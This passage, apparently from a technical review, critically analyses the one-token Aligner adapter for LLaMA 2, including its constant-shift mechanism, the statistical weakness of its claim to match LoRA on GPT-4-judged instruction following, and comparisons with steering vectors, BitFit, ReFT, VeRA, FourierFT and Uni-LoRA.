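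For example, suppose a head works in two dimensions, the trained token is $p = (2, 1)$, the head's frozen value matrix swaps the two coordinates, and its gate is 0.5. The value is then $(1, 2)$ and the shift is $(0.5, 1)$. Suppose also that two text tokens have ordinary outputs of $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 4)$, and their scores with the prefix are 2 and 0. Each score is alone in its softmax, so both weights are 1. The new outputs are $(3.5, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 5)$. The difference between the two outputs is $(4, -4)$ both before and after the shift.

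In another layer, the value matrix might flip the sign of the second coordinate. That layer maps the same token to $(2, -1)$, and with a gate of −0.1 it adds $(-0.2, 0.1)$. The shift can therefore differ between layers even though they share the token.

Zhou and colleagues note this special case. They describe a token's vector as following a path through the layers, and alignment as a constant shift applied along that path. This description is exact for what the adapter adds in each layer but less exact for where the path ends, because later layers respond to the shift in ways that depend on the text.

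Unlike in ordinary prefix tuning, the text can't scale the vector that one-token Aligner adds. But Aligner can reproduce the frozen model exactly when its gates are set to zero. Li and colleagues prove that an ordinary prefix can't do this, except in heads whose output is always zero.

The simplification has a practical use. Another frozen matrix, $W_O$, combines the heads' outputs, so the total shift in a layer is

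$$b^\ell = \sum_h \beta^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h}_O\, W^{\ell,h}_V\, p$$

After training, a developer can calculate $b^\ell$ once for each layer and add it directly, without prefix attention. In the classification by Li and colleagues, prefixes with an input-dependent softmax can't fold into the existing weights by the usual rules, but some additions to a token's vector can go into a bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its output. The vector $b^\ell$ is one of these additions, though LLaMA's attention has no bias term, so the developer would have to create one. The expanded shifts take 122,880 numbers, but the 5,056 trained ones are enough to recompute them.

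### What a second token adds

With two tokens, queries and keys matter again. Write $w_i$ for the weight on the second token:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \tilde{v}_1 + w_i\,(\tilde{v}_2 - \tilde{v}_1), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-q_i \cdot (\tilde{k}_2 - \tilde{k}_1)/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The text token's query now determines where the shift falls on the line between two values. In the example, let the second trained token be $(0, 3)$, which the value matrix turns into $(3, 0)$. The first text token has scores of 2 and 0 with the two prefix tokens, and the second text token has scores of 0 and 2. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12 for the first text token, and 0.12 and 0.88 for the second.

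| | Ordinary output | Shift with one prefix token | Shift with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text token | (3, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.62, 0.88) |
| Second text token | (−1, 4) | (0.5, 1) | (1.38, 0.12) |

*On Zero-Initialized Attention* describes such prefixes as a mixture of experts, a design in which a model selects among several small components according to the input. Each prefix token is one expert, and the attention weights determine the selection. One-token Aligner has only one expert, so there is nothing to select, whereas with ten tokens each head can mix ten values.

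The ten-token version therefore differs from the one-token version in kind as well as size. Each trained vector now has to attract attention through the key matrix as well as set a direction through the value matrix, as Wang and colleagues note about ordinary prefix tuning. A single Aligner token only has to set a direction. Some of the extra freedom may go unused, because the shift would again be nearly constant if attention to the ten tokens hardly varied with the input, as Petrov and colleagues found for ordinary prefixes.

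### What a constant shift can and cannot do

Within a layer, a one-token Aligner applies the same shift to every token of every text, so it can't shift the answer without also shifting the question. Like LLaMA-Adapter, it also can't redirect that layer's attention among the text tokens.

The same shift can then affect texts differently, because an MLP neuron that sets negative inputs to zero works like a threshold. Suppose a neuron that promotes refusal receives −0.4 when a request is dangerous and −3 when it is harmless, so it is off both times. A shift that adds 1 changes these inputs to 0.6 and −2, which turns the neuron on only for the dangerous request. LLaMA's MLPs use a smoother function, but the same thing can happen. Later layers also compute their queries and keys from shifted vectors, so attention there can change within the limits described for prefixes in general.

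A constant shift can therefore produce behaviour that depends on the text if the frozen model already represents the relevant difference. In the example, pretraining had separated dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the shift only moved both relative to the threshold. If both kinds of request had produced the same vectors throughout the model, no constant shift could have made it respond to them differently.

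Sharing the token also prevents its values from being chosen independently in each layer. The value matrices in LLaMA 2 7B are square, so if one is invertible, $p$ can be chosen to give any desired values in that layer. But the same $p$ fixes the values in the other 29 layers, where only the gates can adjust them. Separate tokens for each layer would remove this constraint and come close to training a free bias in every layer, another small adapter covered later.

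### What the gates contribute

The gates are 19% of the parameters in one-token Aligner, compared with under 0.1% in LLaMA-Adapter, and they do more than control the strength. Given a fixed $p$, each head contributes one direction to the layer's shift, and its gate sets how far to go in that direction, or reverses it. A layer with 32 heads can therefore combine 32 directions. A single gate for the whole layer could only make one fixed shift longer or shorter. (One of the 5,056 numbers is redundant, because doubling $p$ and halving every gate changes nothing.)

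Zhou and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the trained gates within a layer was larger in higher layers. They think this fits the idea that upper layers need bigger changes to adapt to a task. But the standard deviation measures how much the gates vary between heads in a layer. The size of the shift also depends on how the frozen matrices transform $p$, so larger gates don't necessarily produce a larger shift.

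The Aligner paper compares the vectors that Aligner and LLaMA-Adapter learned from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions, and from MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems. For each method, about half the numbers in the trained vectors were exactly the same for both datasets, and many of the others were almost the same. On a two-dimensional plot, each method's vectors for the two tasks nearly coincided, while the vectors of the two methods were clearly apart.

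Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model needs very little change to adapt to a different task. Another explanation is that training hardly moved the vectors. Training on two datasets would be unlikely to produce exactly the same numbers independently, so the matching entries probably kept a shared starting value. If the vectors were stored at low precision, rounding could have erased very small updates. If the vectors did barely move, much of the adaptation could lie in the gates, which would be selecting among directions in a largely random vector. Training only the 960 gate parameters, with $p$ frozen at random values, would test this.

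The same doubt applies to the paper's stronger claim that the method effectively tuned a seven-billion-parameter model with "merely about 100 parameters". If this refers to the entries of the token that changed noticeably, it leaves out the gates. All 960 gates start at zero, so every gate that has any effect has changed.

### The failed attempt with prompt tuning

Prompt tuning can also use a single token, and at 4,096 parameters it would be slightly smaller than Aligner. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) describes prompt tuning as the most parameter-efficient of the trainable methods it compares. Zhou and colleagues tried prompt tuning but could not get meaningful responses after many training attempts, which they present as a sign of how important the global token is.

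Like Aligner, a trained prompt vector at the very start of the input gives every layer a key and a value that don't depend on the text that follows. This is because a token in a model like LLaMA can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. But Aligner sends $p$ directly to each layer's key and value matrices, while a prompt vector reaches the upper layers only through the lower ones and has no gates.

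An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that direct access to the layers matters a great deal. They adapted RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to find the answer to a question within a passage of text. Prompt tuning gave exactly the right answer 1.2% of the time. P-tuning v2, which trains vectors for every layer, reached 88.5%, and their zero-start attention reached 88.8%, close to the 88.9% of full fine-tuning. None of these methods shares a vector between layers. The failure of one-token prompt tuning is therefore a reason to connect the adapter to every layer, but it is little evidence for using the same token in all of them. One-token prompt tuning might also have worked with better training settings.

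### Other methods called Aligner

In *Aligner: Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a better-known method with the same name. They train a separate language model that takes a question and another model's answer and writes a corrected answer. Their correction models have 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters, so even the smallest has about 400,000 times as many as the one-token adapter. The method is efficient because one trained corrector can serve many models, including those available only through a company's interface, since it doesn't need access to their weights. The 7B version raised harmlessness scores by an average of 23.8% across 11 models.

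In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) also train separate models that can align any language model. They train these models on synthetic data. In the following sections, "Aligner" always means the shared prefix token.

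## What "matching LoRA" on instruction following means

To test instruction following, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two 2023 models, LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, with one-token Aligner, ten-token Aligner, LLaMA-Adapter and LoRA, for up to eight epochs on the Alpaca instructions. Each model then answered the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, open requests such as "Can you explain the basics of quantum computing?". For each question, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compared Aligner's answer with each competing method's and scored it a win, a loss or a tie.

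The adjusted win rate counts a tie as half a win, so 0.5 means neither method is ahead. One-token Aligner had 20 wins, 26 losses and 34 ties against LoRA at 7B, which gives $(20 + 17)/80 = 0.463$.

| Base model and opponent | One token: wins/losses/ties | Rate | Ten tokens: wins/losses/ties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LoRA | 20/26/34 | 0.463 | 26/25/29 | 0.506 |
| 7B, LLaMA-Adapter | 26/35/19 | 0.444 | 28/26/26 | 0.513 |
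| 13B, LoRA | 16/31/33 | 0.406 | 21/28/31 | 0.456 |
| 13B, LLaMA-Adapter | 22/28/30 | 0.463 | 27/27/26 | 0.500 |

Zhou and colleagues call the one-token version competitive, though it was behind in all four of its comparisons. They also write that the ten-token version outperforms LoRA at 7B, based on 26 wins and 25 losses. The paper reports 0.528 for the ten-token version against LLaMA-Adapter at 7B, but the score calculated from the verdicts is 0.513.

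GPT-4 also scored each answer by itself on a scale of ten. These are the averages:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner, one token | 5.363 | 5.625 |
| Aligner, ten tokens | 5.694 | 5.725 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 5.713 | 5.800 |
| LoRA | 5.625 | 6.1625 |

Zhou and colleagues describe these differences as minimal. That seems fair for ten tokens at 7B, but not for one token at 13B, which trails LoRA by 0.54. LoRA gained the same 0.54 when the base model grew from 7B to 13B, so the 13B model with one token scored the same as the 7B model with LoRA. The paper doesn't report how much the scores varied between questions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

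### What 80 questions can show

A different set of 80 questions would have produced somewhat different rates. To estimate how different, count each win as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0. With $w$ wins and $t$ ties in $n$ questions and an adjusted win rate of $\bar{x}$, the standard deviation of these values is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{w + t/4}{n} - \bar{x}^2}$$

For one token against LoRA at 7B, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{28.5/80 - 0.4625^2} = 0.377$. Dividing by $\sqrt{80}$ gives a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.55, which is compatible with either a tie or a clear lead for LoRA. At 13B the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.49, which excludes a tie. Both intervals for ten tokens against LoRA include a tie.

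The 13B result is moderate evidence that one-token Aligner is worse than LoRA. It is one of eight comparisons, and if the methods were equal and the comparisons independent, at least one of the eight intervals would exclude a tie about a third of the time. But the 7B result points the same way. Across the two sizes, one-token Aligner has 36 wins and 57 losses against LoRA, a rate of 0.434 with an interval from 0.38 to 0.49. That interval is probably too narrow, because both sizes answered the same questions.

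The calculation also leaves out random variation in training and in GPT-4's verdicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If 0.042 were 40% too small, the true figure would be 0.07, and the 13B interval would include a tie.

None of this shows that the methods are equal at 7B. A five-question test would almost never detect a difference between two methods, however large. With 80 questions, Aligner's win rate against LoRA would have to be as low as about 0.38 for this kind of test to detect the difference 80% of the time.

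Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, explains that to claim equality, researchers must first declare a margin, the largest difference that would still count as a match. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true difference is within that margin in either direction. In practice, the 90% interval for the difference must fit entirely within the margin. For one token against LoRA at 7B, the 90% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.53, which would support equality only if the researchers had decided in advance that a rate of 0.39 counts as matching. Zhou and colleagues declared no margin in advance, and neither did the researchers behind any of the 16 claims Singh audited that a compressed model performs as well as the original.

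Two models with equal average scores can also differ on many individual questions. Singh describes two compressed versions of one model whose accuracy on mathematics problems differed by 0.58 points, although one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems. Ten-token Aligner and LoRA were nearly tied at 7B, yet GPT-4 preferred one answer on 51 of the 80 questions. Some of those preferences will be noise, but a user who switched between the adapters could still notice a change.

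### Whether the LoRA baseline was strong enough

When a small adapter matches LoRA, the adapter may be good or the LoRA baseline may be weak. Zhou and colleagues used a rank-8 baseline and, judging by their parameter count, applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, which is the weaker placement.

They also kept each method's usual learning rate, a setting that can greatly change LoRA's results. Lee, Ko and colleagues' *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that on mathematics problems with the small model Gemma 3 1B, LoRA reached 6.9% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.000011, 20.5% at 0.00063 and 0% at 0.0063. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a similarly large effect on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where LoRA's average score rose from 55.2 to 79.7 as the learning rate increased.

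This omission is common. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA presented results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and its variants, most of the reported improvements disappeared and the methods scored within one or two percentage points of each other. These methods are all forms of LoRA, so the result doesn't predict how a tuned Aligner would score. Without a learning rate search, either Aligner or LoRA could have scored below its best in 2023.

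The choice of checkpoint, the saved state of a model at some point in training, adds another uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues compared the models after the fifth and eighth epochs and kept the better one, but didn't state which data they used to choose. If they used the Vicuna questions themselves, each method's score is partly due to luck in the selection. LoRA has over 800 times as many parameters as one-token Aligner and might start memorising the training examples sooner, so its best checkpoint could have come before the fifth epoch and been missed.

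### What GPT-4's preferences measure

The Vicuna test measures which answer GPT-4 prefers, and that preference can depend on things other than quality. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that language models acting as judges favour the answer they see first and the longer answer.

In the sample verdicts printed in the Aligner paper, Aligner's answer comes first. If that order held throughout and GPT-4 favoured first answers, the rates in the table overstate Aligner's performance, though by how much is uncertain. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The share of wins for the first position differed from one half by between 0.002 and 0.192, depending on the judge. The GPT-4 of 2023 was not tested, but for its successor GPT-4o the difference was 0.045. A bias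 of that size towards the first answer would mean that Aligner's 0.463 against LoRA was really about 0.42. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this problem.

Length is harder to deal with. Zhou and colleagues write that they couldn't easily tell which model's answers were better, except where the lengths obviously differed. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their judges, with correlations below 0.011. But *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested judges on expanded versions of answers, found that three judges, including a Llama model, clearly preferred the longer version, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Norman and colleagues looked at ordinary pairs of answers, whereas *Judging the Judges* looked at what happens when extra text is the main difference. Neither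 study settles how the 2023 GPT-4 treated Aligner's answers. Many of the printed answers, from both Aligner and its competitors, also stop mid-sentence, so the judge could not see whether the model would have finished well.

Judges also disagree with people more often than their headline figures suggest. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert human verdicts, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 83% of the time. Norman and colleagues also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

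$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.45. Part of the gap between the 83% agreement and this kappa probably comes from ties, which the 83% leaves out. Ties made up 24% to 43% of the verdicts in Aligner's comparisons.

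Errors of this kind make two methods look more equal than they are. Suppose that Aligner's true rate is 0.40 but one verdict in five is a coin toss. The expected result is $0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.42$, which is closer to a tie. Such noise helps someone who wants to show that two methods match, so they lack the incentive to reduce it that someone claiming an improvement would have. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT's verdicts fluctuate a lot between versions. They add that GPT-3.5, an older and weaker judge, rated Aligner better in all the 7B comparisons they tried.

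### Checkable instructions and long conversations

A preference between two answers doesn't show whether either one followed the user's instructions. If the request is for exactly 100 words without the letter "e", the preferred answer may break both rules. IFEval, a benchmark also from 2023, avoids this problem with 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. Leading models now score close to 100% on it. Its successor, IFBench, adds 58 types and keeps the training types separate from the test types, so a model can't score well just by training on the tested rules.

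By late 2026 the harder tests combined several instructions over a conversation. In ComplexIF, users add one to three checkable constraints over 4 to 10 turns, and a model passes only if its last reply satisfies all of them. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had solved it at least once in eight attempts, so every task is solvable. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. None of the 14 is from the newest generation. Most models passed about a third as many tasks with three constraints as with one. Letting the open model Qwen3.5 27B reason before it answered raised its pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6% without further training.

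The second part of ComplexIF covers instructions that no program can check, such as keeping a certain tone, so a judge model decides whether each requirement is met. Replacing the judge changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking of the 14 models nearly the same. This supports using the benchmark to compare very different models. The ranking may be less stable for two adapters on the same base model, because their scores may be closer together than those of most of the 14 models.

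Yes-or-no questions seem to suit judges better than general preferences. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (*SEQUOR*, 2026) had models write answers that deliberately obeyed or broke a given instruction. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, classified 93.6% of the answers correctly, but deliberate violations may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

SEQUOR's conversations run for 50 turns. With a single instruction given at the start, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three instructions given together, and by 63% with instructions added one after another. Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 turns, but their conversations are much shorter, and every model tested sees the same earlier replies, written by a strong model. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own earlier replies, including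 its mistakes.

Developers now train for these skills directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on conversations in which a model must keep following a standing instruction, apply a conditional instruction only when its condition is met, combine a general rule with a one-turn request, or drop an instruction the user has replaced. Related training on single requests improved the model's IFBench score by 24.7%.

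Aligner's test covered very little of this. Most of Vicuna's questions are requests for an explanation or a piece of writing, and Alpaca consists of single requests. If the training data teach only a simple skill, adapters of very different sizes may all learn it, and the comparison can't show what the larger ones could have learned from harder data. Tracking which instructions are still in force might be a skill that a larger adapter would learn better. One-token Aligner adds the same shift to every token in a layer, so the frozen model would have to do the tracking. That may be enough if the model already learned to do this in pretraining, but the 2023 experiment didn't test it. Running the old adapters on ComplexIF wouldn't help much either, because Aligner and LoRA were both trained on Alpaca, which has no conversations.

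### What a fair test of equality would need

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of Aligner's result, no later comparison of small adapters that includes it, and no public peer review. The claim that Aligner matches LoRA on instruction following therefore depends on one set of experiments.

A better test would start with the margin, because the margin determines the number of questions. If the two methods are truly equal, the number needed for an 80% chance of confirming it is

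$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\, s}{m}\right)^2$$

where $m$ is the margin and $s$ is the standard deviation defined above. (Singh's tables use 0.842 in place of 1.282. This gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, but both pass together only 60% of the time.) With $s$ at 0.377, as in the 7B comparison, a margin of 0.05 takes about 490 questions and a margin of 0.02 about 3,000. If Aligner is in fact slightly worse than LoRA, confirming that it is within the margin takes more.

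Each method would need its own learning rate search, and LoRA should also be tested on the MLPs. Checkpoints should be chosen using questions that are not used in the final comparison. Training each method several times would show how much of a difference is due to chance in training, which adding more questions cannot measure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question and reporting the standard error of the difference. For GPT-4's scores out of ten, this would have shown whether the difference between 5.625 and 6.1625 was reliable.

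The test also has to be able to detect a difference when there is one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses two kinds of control for this, and both would be easy to adapt. One compares things that don't differ, such as two sets of answers from the same LoRA model, which should score about the same. The other compares things with a known difference, which here could be the untrained LLaMA 2 with a few example answers in its prompt and the same model with LoRA. Aligner's instruction-following tables include no untrained model. If one did nearly as well as LoRA on the Vicuna questions, matching LoRA there would be a small achievement. If it did very badly, even a rate of 0.406 would mean that about 5,000 trained parameters had produced most of the improvement.

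## Other adapters with a few thousand parameters

One-token Aligner adds a fixed vector to every token in each adapted layer. Some other small adapters train such vectors directly, without a prefix token, or train changes that vary with the token. Others change the weight matrices, as LoRA does, but generate those changes from far fewer trained parameters. Several of these methods could use only a few thousand trainable parameters, but the smallest number with published results on instruction following outside the Aligner paper appears to be 64,000.

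### Biases and other constant shifts

*BitFit* (2021) trains only a model's existing biases (the constants that layers add to their outputs), plus a new final layer for classification. In BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the biases are less than 0.1% of all parameters, yet training them gave results comparable to full fine-tuning.

In attention, the effect of a bias depends on where it sits. A bias on the values shifts a head's output by the same vector for every token, because the attention weights add up to one. One-token Aligner produces the same kind of shift. A bias $b_K$ on the keys changes the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ to

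$$q_i \cdot (k_j + b_K) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot b_K$$

The added term is the same for every $j$, so softmax cancels it and the bias does nothing. BitFit can therefore leave the key biases frozen, which cut its trainable parameters by 11.1% in a summarisation test in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023). A bias $b_Q$ on the queries does have an effect:

$$(q_i + b_Q) \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j$$

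Here the added term depends on $j$, so training can move attention towards certain kinds of tokens. One-token Aligner can do this only indirectly, in later layers.

BitFit's best results may be partly due to how researchers chose the checkpoint. *VeRA* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2023) reprints older scores for RoBERTa base on six GLUE tasks, where BitFit averages 85.4 and full fine-tuning 85.2. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* that earlier studies picked the checkpoint with the best test score and, on some tasks, started from a model already trained on a related task. When they chose checkpoints using separate data, BitFit averaged 81.1 on the same six tasks, 3.3 points behind full fine-tuning.

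LLaMA models have no biases, so BitFit has nothing to train in them, and there appears to be no test of it on instruction following. The closest substitute is RED, the method that Wu and colleagues propose. It multiplies each number in an MLP's output $h$ by a trained factor and adds a trained bias:

$$h' = s \odot h + b$$

The factors $s$ start at one and the biases $b$ at zero, so training begins from the original model. In LLaMA 2 7B, each of the 32 layers has two vectors of 4,096 numbers, for a total of 262,144 parameters. Only $b$ is a constant shift, since the effect of $s$ depends on the token. On three GLUE tasks, the average score fell from 82.4 to 81.1 without the factors and to 70.0 without the biases. The biases therefore contributed more to the score than the factors on those tasks, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on instruction following.

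### Steering vectors trained on mathematics

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a developer adds to every token's vector at a chosen layer. Early steering vectors needed no training because researchers computed them as the difference between a model's internal vectors for two contrasting prompts, such as a positive and a negative one.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, instead trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding each solution whose boxed answer was correct. In Llama 3.1 8B the vectors have $32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ parameters in total. Training these vectors is close to training a separate bias for every layer, without the constraint that Aligner's shared token imposes.

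These are the accuracies, in percent, after training on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Model | Before training | Steering vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

Sinii and colleagues also trained and tested on MATH, a harder dataset. Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, LoRA beat the steering vectors in 13, usually by a few points. In their table, steering vectors fell behind full fine-tuning in ten cases, and LoRA closed the gap completely in two and narrowed it in seven, although they write that LoRA always closes it. They tried only a narrow range of training settings, so these gaps could change with better tuning.

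The jump from 1% to 70% also overstates how much the vectors improved the model's mathematical ability. Answers outside the box received no credit, so part of the gain may come from learning to put the answer there.

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector in one layer at a time. This takes 4,096 parameters in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fewer than one-token Aligner uses. In most layers, the vector improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. No single-layer vector matched a full set of vectors when the model sampled its answers, although several did when it always chose the most likely token.

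A vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5 Math 7B closed more than half the gap to full fine-tuning. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In the Llama model, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap, and the first word it promoted most was "Step".

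The vector in the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model improved accuracy more, and it worked much as Aligner does. Feeding it only into the value calculation of one attention head in the last layer recovered the full gain, while feeding it into any single query or key calculation had little effect. A new vector trained between attention and the MLP, where Aligner adds its shift, did equally well.

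The follow-up also measured how the effect of a constant shift changes in later layers. For each token, it measured the cosine similarity between the direction of the resulting change and the average direction over the dataset, where 1 means the same direction. In the Qwen model, the similarity was always at least 0.8 in the next layer. It fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3. The effect of a fixed shift therefore comes to depend partly on the text, though tokens still share a common direction.

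### Steering compared with prompting and LoRA

Steering vectors have done less well at bringing a chosen concept into a model's answers. *AxBench* (2025) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting did best on average, followed closely by fine-tuning methods including LoRA. The only steering method that came near them was ReFT-r1, which was competitive with prompting on the 2B model but well behind on the 9B model. *AxBench* also reports that larger steering vectors harm the model's other abilities. This may be a general problem with constant shifts, because one strength has to suit every text.

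Better training has narrowed the gap between steering vectors and prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a vector on pairs of answers, one with a target concept and one without. The first objective is for the model to prefer the answer with the concept when the vector is added, and the second is for it to suppress the concept. On Gemma models from 2B to 27B parameters, this method came much closer to prompting but still performed worse overall. In suppression, it had an advantage over prompting because it resisted adversarial prompts that defeated an ordinary instruction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a way to train a vector together with the factor that sets its strength, which researchers otherwise choose separately.

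Sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into many separate features, did poorly in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated the autoencoders' performance. In their experiments, steering with features chosen and named using labelled data came close to LoRA's reference score.

These comparisons test whether a model can work one concept into its answers, a much narrower task than following instructions in general. They show that a constant vector can perform comparably to LoRA on some tasks and worse on others, even with the same starting model.

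### Edits that depend on the token

Representation fine-tuning changes internal vectors, like steering, but lets the change depend on the vector. Its main version, LoReFT, comes from *ReFT* (2024) and replaces a token's vector $h$ with

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$ and $W$ are trained matrices with $r$ rows, and $b$ is a list of $r$ trained numbers. The rows of $R$ are perpendicular to each other and have length one. $Rh$ gives $r$ coordinates of the vector, $Wh + b$ gives their new values, and $R^\top$ converts the difference into a change to the vector. The rest of the vector doesn't change.

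With $r = 1$, $R = (1, 0)$, $W = (0, 0.5)$ and $b = 1$, for example, LoReFT replaces the first coordinate of each token vector with half the second plus one. It maps $(3, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 4)$ to $(3, 4)$, so the first coordinate changes by −2 for one token and +4 for the other. A constant shift would change both by the same amount. When $W = R$, LoReFT's edit reduces to the constant shift $R^\top b$.

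LoReFT acts only on a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and it changes the answer because the answer's tokens attend to the edited ones. On arithmetic problems with written-out steps, LLaMA 7B averaged 42.6% when trained with LoReFT and 46.9% with LoRA. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, where the answer is short, LoReFT scored 80.2% and LoRA 74.7%. *ReFT* suggests that the edit's effect weakens as the answer gets longer, though it also notes that the arithmetic tasks are harder. The mathematics results with steering vectors fit the explanation about answer length, because those vectors act on every token, but the results come from different models and a different kind of training.

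### Generating LoRA's matrices from fewer numbers

Standard LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible, trains 524,288 parameters when applied to the query and value matrices of LLaMA 2 7B. Three methods train fewer by fixing in advance how the trained parameters determine the weight changes.

VeRA gives every layer the same two random matrices, $A$ and $B$, and never trains them. It trains only two lists of scaling factors for each weight matrix:

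$$\Delta W = \Lambda_b B \Lambda_d A$$

$\Lambda_d$ scales each of the $r$ outputs of $A$, and $\Lambda_b$ scales each output of $B$. The factors in $\Lambda_b$ start at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. A weight matrix with 4,096 outputs needs $4{,}096 + r$ trained parameters. Even with $r = 1$, adapting the query and value matrices of LLaMA 2 7B would take 262,208 parameters, so VeRA in this form cannot get down to a few thousand.

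FourierFT can. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Discrete Fourier Transform*, build the weight change as a sum of waves. They choose $n$ pairs of frequencies $(j_l, k_l)$ at random, use the same pairs in all layers, and train one coefficient $c_l$ per pair for each weight matrix. Since the coefficients are real numbers, their formula for the entry in row $p$ and column $q$ of a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix comes to

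$$\Delta W_{pq} = \alpha \sum_{l=1}^{n} c_l \cos\left(2\pi\left(\frac{p\,j_l}{d_1} + \frac{q\,k_l}{d_2}\right)\right)$$

Each coefficient sets the height of one wave across the whole matrix. With $n = 1{,}000$ and 64 adapted matrices, LLaMA 2 7B has 64,000 trainable parameters. Each wave has rank at most 2, but 1,000 waves together can produce a change of much higher rank than LoRA usually allows. Training can adjust the heights of the waves but can't choose which waves to use. The choice of pattern affects accuracy. On RTE, a small GLUE task, RoBERTa base reached 79.1% with Fourier waves and 72.7% with random patterns.

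Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-LoRA*, use a single trained vector for the entire model. They assign every entry of LoRA's $A$ and $B$ matrices, in all layers, to one of $d$ groups at random. All entries in a group share one trained number, apart from a fixed scaling. In matrix form,

$$\theta_D = P\,\theta_d$$

where $\theta_d$ is the trained vector, $\theta_D$ lists all the LoRA entries, and $P$ records the assignment. The same equation covers VeRA and FourierFT with other choices of $P$. It also covers LoRA-XS, which, like TinyLoRA, a later section discusses.

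All three methods change weight matrices, so the vector they add, $\Delta W x$, depends on the token vector $x$, whereas a constant shift adds the same vector to every token.

Uni-LoRA also offers the closest available test of Aligner's other main idea, sharing trained parameters across layers. Li and colleagues compared their shared vector with a version that had the same total number of parameters but gave each layer its own. On four GLUE tasks with RoBERTa large, the shared version scored 0 to 0.4 points higher, which is within the variation between runs, so sharing did no harm but gave no clear advantage. This result may not carry over to Aligner, where all layers share one direction rather than a random scatter of weights.

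### Results on instruction following

The table gives each method's score and LoRA's score from the same paper, with LoRA's parameter count in brackets. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 rates the answers out of ten. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. UltraFeedback is a set of instructions with answers selected for quality.

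| Method | Base model | Training data | Parameters | Test | Score | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourierFT | LLaMA 2 7B | Alpaca | 64,000 | MT-Bench | 5.18 | 5.20 (33.5M) |
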